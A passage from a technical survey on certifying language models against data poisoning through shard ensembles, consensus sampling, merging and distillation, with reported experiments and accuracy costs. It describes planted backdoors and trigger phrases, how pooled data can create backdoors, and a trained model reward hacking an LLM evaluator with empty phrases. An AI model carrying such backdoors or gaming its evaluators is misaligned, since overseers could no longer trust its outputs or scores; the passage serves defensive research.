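| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students gave bad advice in 2.5 to 5.0 percent of their medical responses. They recognised the user's intent in 86.4 to 87.5 percent of requests, about as often as the individual teachers, compared with 65.8 percent for the base model.

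The quorum rule fails with three harmful teachers, as expected, because they form a quorum by themselves. It also produced 13 bad answers with two harmful teachers, which is more worrying because two should have been too few to form a quorum. Bad advice consists mostly of ordinary words, so a benign teacher may give many of them enough probability to complete the quorum.

The base-relative rule still worked when three of the four teachers were harmful, whereas a plain vote would probably have followed the majority. The rule falls back to the base model if even one benign teacher disagrees, and the base model hardly ever gave bad advice. If it had, the fallback would have reintroduced the behaviour.

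The harmful teachers all trained on the same answers and differed only in their random seeds, as did the benign ones. The experiment therefore shows how well each rule works with a given number of harmful teachers, but not whether data from independent vendors would have different faults.

Another experiment is closer to an ensemble trained on disjoint shards. Narang and colleagues split a mix of bad medical answers and joke examples into five non-overlapping shards, and added a sixth with good medical answers. Out of 320 medical responses, pooled training gave 28 bad ones, weight merging 43, the minimum rule 22 and the base-relative rule 5, compared with 3 for the base model. In this experiment the student did worse than the combined teachers, with 12 bad answers instead of 5 and jokes in 203 responses instead of 251. They caution that the two runs used somewhat different model and judge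 versions, so training the student may not be the only cause.

### Why pooling and merging can keep the harm

Pooling sources can create a backdoor that the poisoned source wouldn't produce alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a model trained only on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn a backdoor, but learns it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones. The clean examples must have the same task and format as the poisoned ones. They show how to behave without the trigger, which helps the model identify the trigger as the cause of the bad behaviour. Training a separate teacher on each source avoids this mixing, unless the hostile source itself includes suitable clean examples.

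Weight merging preserves whatever the merged models have in common. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with one fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both had become misaligned on subjects unrelated to their fine-tuning, and the merged model kept 83 to 96 percent of this misalignment at every mixing ratio. When a misaligned model was merged in equal parts with a harmless one, almost none of the misalignment remained.

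However, the bad behaviour a model was directly trained on fades more slowly. When Zhou and Rodolà gave the harmless model 40 percent of the weight, one medical model kept 10 percent of its broad misalignment but 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions could therefore think it much safer than it is.

Zhou and Rodolà also provide evidence that some abilities, like the bias towards one bank in the Heron example, arise only from training on two datasets together. They tested how often models could extract a secret word from the internal activity of another model that was trained to hide it. A model trained on two related tasks found the word 23.7 percent of the time. Models trained on either task alone found it at most 9.5 percent of the time, and none of the merges of those two models exceeded 12.6 percent.

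### Agreement on whole answers

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, look for agreement on complete answers instead of single tokens. The developer chooses $s$, the number of the $k$ models to assume safe, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. In each attempt, the algorithm draws an answer $y$ from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

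$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)},$$

where $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(s)}(y)$ are the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models give the answer. If it accepts none of the $R$ answers, it abstains.

Suppose three of four models give an answer a probability of 8 in a trillion, and the fourth gives it zero. With $s=3$, the three smallest probabilities average 5.33 in a trillion and all four average 6 in a trillion, so the algorithm accepts the answer with probability 5.33/6, or about 89 percent. With $s=1$, it always rejects the answer because the smallest probability is zero. Under either setting, it also rejects any answer that has a nonzero probability under only one model.

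Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average chance under the $s$ safest models. If each of these has a risk of one in a million and $R$ is 20, the combined risk is at most 20 in a million. The other models can't raise this bound. It also doesn't weaken as answers get longer, but it does when the minimum rule works token by token.

The method can abstain often because language models seldom assign similar probabilities to the same long text. When Narang and colleagues tried it on the planted prefixes, it abstained on all 64 requests. In the medical test with $s=1$, it gave no bad advice but answered only one or two of the 80 questions. With one harmful teacher and $s=3$, it answered 78 questions and gave one bad answer, but this setting works only if the developer is right that at least three of the four teachers are safe.

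Kalai and colleagues had more success with images. One of three sources put an invisible credit card number in every image it made. With $s=2$, the algorithm returned none of these images for 30 prompts, and with four attempts it never abstained. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, which separately trained models would not.

### A backdoor in preference data

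In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack on the 20-member ensembles that they had tuned on human preferences. They poisoned about 10 percent of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen topic whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured success by how much more often a model trained on the poisoned data mentioned the topic than one trained on clean data. The following table gives this difference in percentage points, first for a single model trained on all the data and then for the ensemble, at the higher of two settings for output randomness.

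| Model | Immigration | Trump | Starbucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 15.7 → 0.00 | 47.0 → 1.86 | 37.1 → 2.97 | 48.9 → 5.73 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 3.34 → 0.44 | 5.87 → 1.56 | 8.40 → 0.89 | 13.3 → 1.11 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 40.5 → 2.90 | 32.3 → 1.48 | 11.9 → 0.22 | 31.1 → 1.93 |

The ensemble did better in every case, but no certificate explains this. A certificate for 20 members covers at most 10 changed examples. Each member trained on 250 batches of 64 to 80 examples, so it processed roughly 1,600 to 2,000 poisoned ones, counting repeats. All 20 members trained on poisoned examples, so the proof does not rule out that the attacker controlled every vote. The table shows resistance to one attack, and another attack with the same amount of poison might succeed.

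It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from voting. To keep total training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each member for only 250. The members may not have trained long enough to learn the backdoor, or they may have memorized the poisoned examples without learning the rule, as Wang and Feizi suggest for images. Testing individual members, or a single model stopped after 250 steps, would help separate these explanations, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report either test.

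### Ensembles of reward models

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a reward model, which learns to score answers by training on people's comparisons of them. A developer could split those comparisons into shards, train one reward model on each shard and combine the models' scores, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Most research on ensembles of reward models is about reducing reward hacking, and the models in these ensembles are not necessarily separate. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an ensemble whose reward models share all but their final layers. A poisoned comparison that changed the shared layers could affect every model.

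*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gains from training on a reward model carry over better when its scores are closer to the true reward, and uses this to explain why averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *HARVE* (2026), conclude in their title that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

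Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give an example of shared errors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and rewarded it when an evaluator, also a language model, judged its solution correct. After long training, the model learned to write empty phrases about "the only logical conclusion", which the evaluator accepted even when the answer was wrong. Its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Averaging the judgments of four different evaluators made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the trained model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answer to 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

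These evaluators were general language models, not reward models trained on separate shards, so the experiment doesn't rule out that disjoint data would help. But it suggests that a model under strong pressure to raise its score will find any weaknesses its evaluators share.

### From planted behaviours to objectives

Researchers tested these methods on unwanted behaviours that they had chosen in advance and could recognise in a single answer, such as a prefix, a favourite animal or a piece of bad advice. A model's objective may be visible only as a slight bias across thousands of answers, or in what an agent does over a long task. None of the experiments gave a combined model a long task. The models that Narang and colleagues and Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. No independent group seems to have repeated the consensus experiments.

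Narang and colleagues also did not test sources that adapt their data to the quorum rule. A vendor that knows the rule could promote its product in wordings that honest data already make fairly likely, since these need little extra support. The 13 bad medical answers that appeared when only two teachers were harmful suggest that this might work.

In a closer test of the argument about objectives, only one shard would contain data that make a model favour one vendor. Researchers would train the ensemble with and without those data and compare how much it spends with that vendor during long purchasing tasks.

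## The accuracy and computing cost of splitting the data

A larger certified radius requires more shards, so each member trains on less data. To withstand 100 bad examples, a developer with 50,000 training examples has to split them among at least 200 members, which gives each member 250 examples or fewer. If that is too few to learn the task, the vote margins shrink and the radius can fall.

### Accuracy by number of shards

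Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off in 2020, and the following table shows their results. The rows marked "shared features" are for SS-DPA, the variant that splits only the labels. In the other rows, members learn only from their own shards. The last column gives the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50 percent.

| Data | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius |
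|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs, plain | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| MNIST, plain | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, shared features | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
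| | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 shards raises the largest possible radius from 25 to 500. But the median radius first falls from 9 to 5, and at 1,000 shards there is none, because that ensemble gets fewer than half of the images right. Accuracy can drop suddenly. Doubling the number of shards for the traffic signs cut it from 89 to 56 percent.

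Handwritten digits are much easier to classify than photographs. A member trained on 50 MNIST digits classifies 77 percent of new digits correctly, while a member trained on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs gets 23 percent right. Voting also recovers most of the lost accuracy on MNIST, because members that misclassify a digit tend to give different wrong answers. When each member is trained on 20 digits, the members are wrong about half of the time, but the ensemble is right 93 percent of the time.

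Sharing the features raises the accuracy of the 1,000-member CIFAR-10 ensemble from 44.52 to 89.02 percent. But the developer has to trust every image, because the radius of 392 covers only false labels.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for any defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if a task needs at least $n$ clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ bad examples in a training set of $N$.

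The formal version concerns a single input $x_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets $x_0$ right with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. The conjecture is that for every learner and every $N$, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the chance of a right answer on $x_0$ to that of a random guess, with an expected number of insertions and deletions that is at most a constant times $N/n$.

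For example, suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, each stating the birthplace of one of 1,000 people, so that each person appears about 50 times. One person's birthplace doesn't help to predict another's, so a learner has to have seen an example about the person it is tested on. It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to have a good chance of that. The conjecture therefore puts the limit on the order of 50,000/1,000 = 50 bad examples. This is clearly right here, since if an attacker deletes the 50 examples about one person, no learner can do better than guess that person's birthplace.

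Partitioning comes close to this limit. With 50 shards of about 1,000 examples, each member has a 63 percent chance of having been trained on an example about the person. About 32 members then give the correct birthplace, and the other 18 answer without that information. If those 18 answers scatter over many towns, the runner-up gets one or two votes and the certified radius is about 15, roughly a third of the number of deletions that would defeat any method.

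The same reasoning applies more generally. Suppose a member trained on $n$ examples gives the right answer with a probability that exceeds that of any wrong answer by $\Delta$. An ensemble of $N/n$ such members has an expected lead of $\Delta N/n$ votes, so its radius is about

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}.$$

If the conjecture holds and the members learn from as few examples as any learner could, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor. A constant factor can still matter in practice, so the conjecture is consistent with the finding that very wide single networks withstood more false labels than ensembles of the same kind of network.

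Wang and colleagues prove bounds of this form for three idealised tasks. The first is memorizing unrelated facts, as in the birthplace example. In the second, the learner can already sort inputs into $k$ perfect clusters and only has to learn each cluster's label, which takes on the order of $k$ labelled examples. An attacker can swap the labels of two clusters by changing about $2/k$ of the data. No learner can detect the swap, because the poisoned data look exactly like clean data in which those two labels are reversed. In the third task, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. When an input is almost as close to the centre of another cloud as to the centre of its own, the learner needs more examples to classify it correctly and an attacker needs less poison to change the result.

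The general claim probably needs an extra condition for noisy labels. Suppose 51 percent of annotators call an ambiguous photograph a cat and 49 percent call it a dog. A learner needs about 4,000 of their labels to identify the more common answer with 90 percent probability, so with a million labels, $N/n$ is about 250. But "cat" leads by about 20,000 labels, so thousands of false labels wouldn't change the result of a simple count. The ratio of this lead to $N/n$ grows as the split gets closer to even. Counting labels is a vote among members with one example each, so this case isn't evidence against partitioning. But it suggests that when single examples are weak evidence, the best shards may be much smaller than $n$.

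The conjecture suggests looking for members that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a set of recipes for generating altered copies of the training images. Members trained this way reached their previous accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. They could therefore use more shards without making the members worse. The number of bad examples the ensemble tolerated at a similar certified accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. Part of the gain came from extra computation, since these members were trained for 600 to 1,000 passes over their shards instead of 200.

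### Harder images and sparser data

Wang and Feizi also measured the accuracy of their ImageNet ensembles. To limit the computation, they divided the width of each network's layers by the square root of $k$, the number of members. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so $k$ narrower networks should together need about as much as one wide network. The following table gives the results on 50,000 test images. In the fourth column, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the ensemble's 100 best guesses.

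| Members | One member, best guess | Ensemble, best guess | Ensemble, 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s |
| 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s |
| 7 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s |
| 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s |
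| 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s |

A sixteen-member ensemble can certify an answer against at most eight bad images out of 1.28 million, and it loses about two thirds of its accuracy in exchange. The main reason is that each member trains on less data, not that the networks are narrower. A network as narrow as those in the four-member ensemble reached 50.72 percent accuracy when Wang and Feizi trained it on all the data, but only 24.02 percent when it was trained on a quarter of the data. Splitting does much less harm on the coarser task of naming 100 candidates, which needs less data.

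Voting was only 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a single member. Wang and Feizi therefore recommend training one member on a small part of the data before building an ensemble, because its accuracy slightly underestimates the ensemble's. The largest number of members that preserves accuracy is then roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples the task needs, which is the same ratio as in the conjecture.

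Some datasets have too few labels to split. Cora-ML is a network of 2,810 papers linked by citations, and the task is to sort them into seven topics. Gosch and colleagues had 843 labels for training. With 80 shards, each member gets about ten labels, or about 1.5 per topic. The ensemble's accuracy was close to 40 percent with 80 shards and just over 20 percent with 100, compared with 78.77 percent for the same kind of model without splitting.

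Gosch and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having each member produce extra labels for itself. A member first passes its few labels along the citations to neighbouring papers and keeps the 50 most confident new labels for each topic. It then trains on these and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. This restored accuracy to about 70 to 80 percent on most of the datasets they tried. The certificate still holds because each member uses only its own labels. As with the shared image features, the method relies on clean data shared by all members, here the papers and their links. It also works only if linked papers tend to have the same topic.

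If an attacker can tamper with the links, the developer has to split those too. With more than about 30 shards of Cora-ML's links, the plain ensemble did worse than a model that ignores links. False links can't affect such a model, so a certificate for the ensemble would be worthless. Gosch and colleagues again solved most of this problem by having each member add links between papers that it predicts have the same topic.

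### What a language model loses with a twentieth of the text

For language models, a scaling law gives a rough estimate of the cost. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts new text, and raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on the Chinchilla model in 2022:

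$$L = E + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. Dividing the text equally among 20 members multiplies each member's third term by $20^\beta$.

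Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and obtained $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2{,}085$ and $\beta = 0.366$, so $20^\beta$ is about 3. The following table compares one model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with two ways of dividing the same text among 20 members. The last two columns are relative to the single model.

| System | Parameters per member | Tokens per member | Predicted loss of one member | Training computation | Computation per token written |
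|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 large members | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2.12 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 small members | 3.5 billion | 70 billion | 2.27 | 1/20 | 1 |

The large members would predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 11 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. The small members are ordinary models with 3.5 billion parameters. A developer can either keep the computation needed to run the system the same and accept much weaker members, or use 20 times as much computation to run somewhat better ones.

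These numbers are uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit to the same experiments has $\beta = 0.28$ and predicts loss increases of 0.21 for the large members and 0.36 for the small ones, instead of 0.15 and 0.30. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another refit, based on 115 points from the original figure. The refit confirms that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but its confidence interval for the exponent behind this rule is more than forty times as wide as the original interval.

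The constant $A$ also depends on the choice of training runs. For models trained on Wikipedia, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) estimates it as 239 from one selection of runs and 4.26 million from another. The estimate for the large members is the less reliable of the two, because they would train on one token per parameter, while the best ratio for a given amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the same best ratio under three ways of counting parameters.

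The predictions are also for single members. Averaging the members' probabilities can't give a higher loss than the members' average loss and usually gives a lower one, but the formula doesn't predict how much lower.

Members could make up for some of the missing text by reading their shards several times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to one billion parameters to measure what repetition achieves. They found that repeated text keeps helping but also causes overfitting, which in the simplest version of their law adds

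$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{M}{U}$$

to the loss. $R$ is the number of extra passes, $U$ the number of different tokens and $P$ a constant. A member with a twentieth of the text and the same number of parameters therefore incurs 20 times the penalty for each extra pass. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, reduced $P$ by about 70 percent, which would bring the factor of 20 down to about 6. Making the members smaller reduces the penalty too.

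Two of their runs show how much halving the data hurts accuracy. Both trained a model with 700 million parameters for five passes over the text. The perplexity was 18.48 with 500 million unique tokens and 22.90 with 250 million, a rise in the loss of 0.21. These models had far less text than a commercial language model, so halving it probably hurt them more than it would hurt a commercial model.

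### Language models trained on separate data

The strongest evidence that separately trained parts can work well together comes from a system without voting. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model for organisations that can't share their data. They started from a model trained on public web text. For each of seven further datasets, such as news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts, they trained an "expert", a new version of some of the public model's layers, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. In the finished system, a component called a router chooses which experts to use for each token at each layer.

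On average over 31 tests, the combined model scored 41 percent higher than the public model. It also beat earlier ways of combining separately trained models, including averaging their outputs or their parameters, by 10.1 percent. It did better than a standard model with experts that had trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computation. In some tests, no expert trained on a single dataset improved on the public model, but several experts together did.

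FlexOlmo, however, has no vote margin. If the router sends a token to one expert, that expert's data alone may determine the output. The design instead offers exact removal, because deleting an expert removes everything the system learned from its dataset. A developer can therefore measure the influence of a whole dataset without retraining, by comparing outputs with the expert switched on and off. This works only if the developer skips an optional last step that tunes all the router's settings together, because that step lets one dataset affect how the router treats the others. All the experts also still share the public model.

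Research on unlearning provides more direct evidence about shards. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance when someone withdraws consent to their data being used. The standard exact method, SISA, trains separate models on disjoint shards and combines their outputs, so deleting an example requires retraining only one model.

The loss of accuracy from splitting the data varies widely. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), accuracy on SST-2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, fell from 80.73 percent with 5 shards to 79.82 percent with 50 and 78.56 percent with 200. Accuracy on two tabular datasets fell by about 1.4 points each. Retraining on a text shard took a fifth of a second or less, so these models were very small. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports losses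 of less than 0.7 points on three datasets, with training 12 to 15 percent faster. But in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), an image classifier's accuracy fell from 81.67 to 67.21 percent with only a few shards.

Small losses of accuracy in sentiment classification are weak evidence of how well a model trained this way would generate text. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) argues that SISA is impractical for large language models because storing, retraining and running so many of them takes too much storage and computation, and because members trained on different shards diverge as the number of shards grows.

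### Facts in different shards

Average accuracy can hide a loss of rare knowledge. If ten documents mention a fact and a developer randomly assigns them to 20 shards, about eight members train on that fact. Their answer may still win the vote if the other twelve members all give different wrong answers, but not if a common misconception leads all twelve to the same wrong answer.

Questions that require combining facts are harder for the ensemble. Suppose a question requires two facts, such as which company makes a drug and which country that company is based in, and each fact appears in ten documents. Each member has a 40 percent chance of having the first fact in its data, the same chance of having the second, and a 16 percent chance of having both. Only about three of the 20 members could then answer from their own data, while a single model trained on all the data would have all 20 documents.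 Each fact would have to appear in about 27 documents for a majority of the members to have both.

Keeping each source's data together, which the argument about objectives depends on, can make this worse. If all the documents about the drug come from one medical publisher, only one member is trained on them, and the other 19 can outvote that member. The developer could put the relevant documents into every member's prompt, but a poisoned document would then reach all the members.

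Part of the difficulty with rare facts would exist even without partitioning. If only five documents state a fact, an attacker who replaces all five can defeat any method that relies on the training data alone. A system that declines to answer questions about such facts loses accuracy, but no defence could have certified those answers against five replacements.

### Splitting only the fine-tuning data

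Ensemble members can be trained on very small shards if they start from a base model that already has most of the necessary abilities. The largest test is the tool-calling experiment in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, which used 500 shards of 100 examples each. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the base model without fine-tuning. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers of each member, accuracy was 54 percent.

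So 100 examples per member are enough for a useful improvement. But Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we can't tell how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. The certificates required giving up little accuracy if that model would have reached 70 percent, but a lot if it would have reached 95 percent.

In this approach, the bound doesn't cover pretraining, even though the members' high accuracy depends on the base model. Training every member from scratch would extend the bound to pretraining, but with losses like those in the scaling-law example.

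### Training, running and distilling the ensemble

Training an ensemble need not take more computation than training one model. If the members are as large as the single model and make the same number of passes over their data, both methods train on each example the same number of times. The members can also train at the same time on different machines. Very small shards are less efficient because each training run has a fixed start-up overhead. In Levine and Feizi's plain CIFAR-10 experiments, 50 networks took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics card, and 1,000 networks took about five hours.

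SISA reduces the computation needed to retrain after a deletion, since a deletion affects only one shard. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that using more shards further reduces the computation for each deletion but gives the developer more models to train and maintain.

Most of the added computation comes from running the ensemble, because every member has to process every input. Ghitu and Wicker's base model took 0.3 seconds per tool call, while the 500 members, running one after another on a single graphics card, took 150 seconds. With enough hardware to run all 500 at once, the delay would return to 0.3 seconds, but the amount of computation would stay the same. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times as fast, or about 25 seconds per call at best.

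Narrower members reduce the extra computation but don't always eliminate it. Wang and Feizi's 16 narrow networks took almost six times as long as one wide network to classify the test images, but only about half as long to train. The final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks more slowly than the rest as the network gets narrower.

A developer can also stop a vote early once the remaining members can't change the result. Suppose 500 members vote one at a time, and the developer wants a certificate against nine touched members, which requires a margin of 19. If the first 260 all agree, the margin will be at least 20 even if the other 240 all vote for the same rival. The system can then skip those 240 and keep the certificate, saving almost half of the computation.

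Merging the members into one model would remove all the extra computation needed to run an ensemble. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) does this for speech by averaging the parameters of all the shard models. But like federated averaging, this loses the bound on influence that comes from counting votes.

Distillation also produces a single model, and it can preserve the guarantee under the strict conditions described earlier. The developer needs to run the ensemble only to answer the training prompts. At 150 seconds each, 10,000 tool calls would take about 17 days on one graphics card, or a little over four hours on 100 cards. After that, a student the size of one member would again need only 0.3 seconds per call. If the ensemble chooses the wrong tool a third of the time, though, about a third of the student's training examples will be wrong, and the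 student would learn those mistakes.
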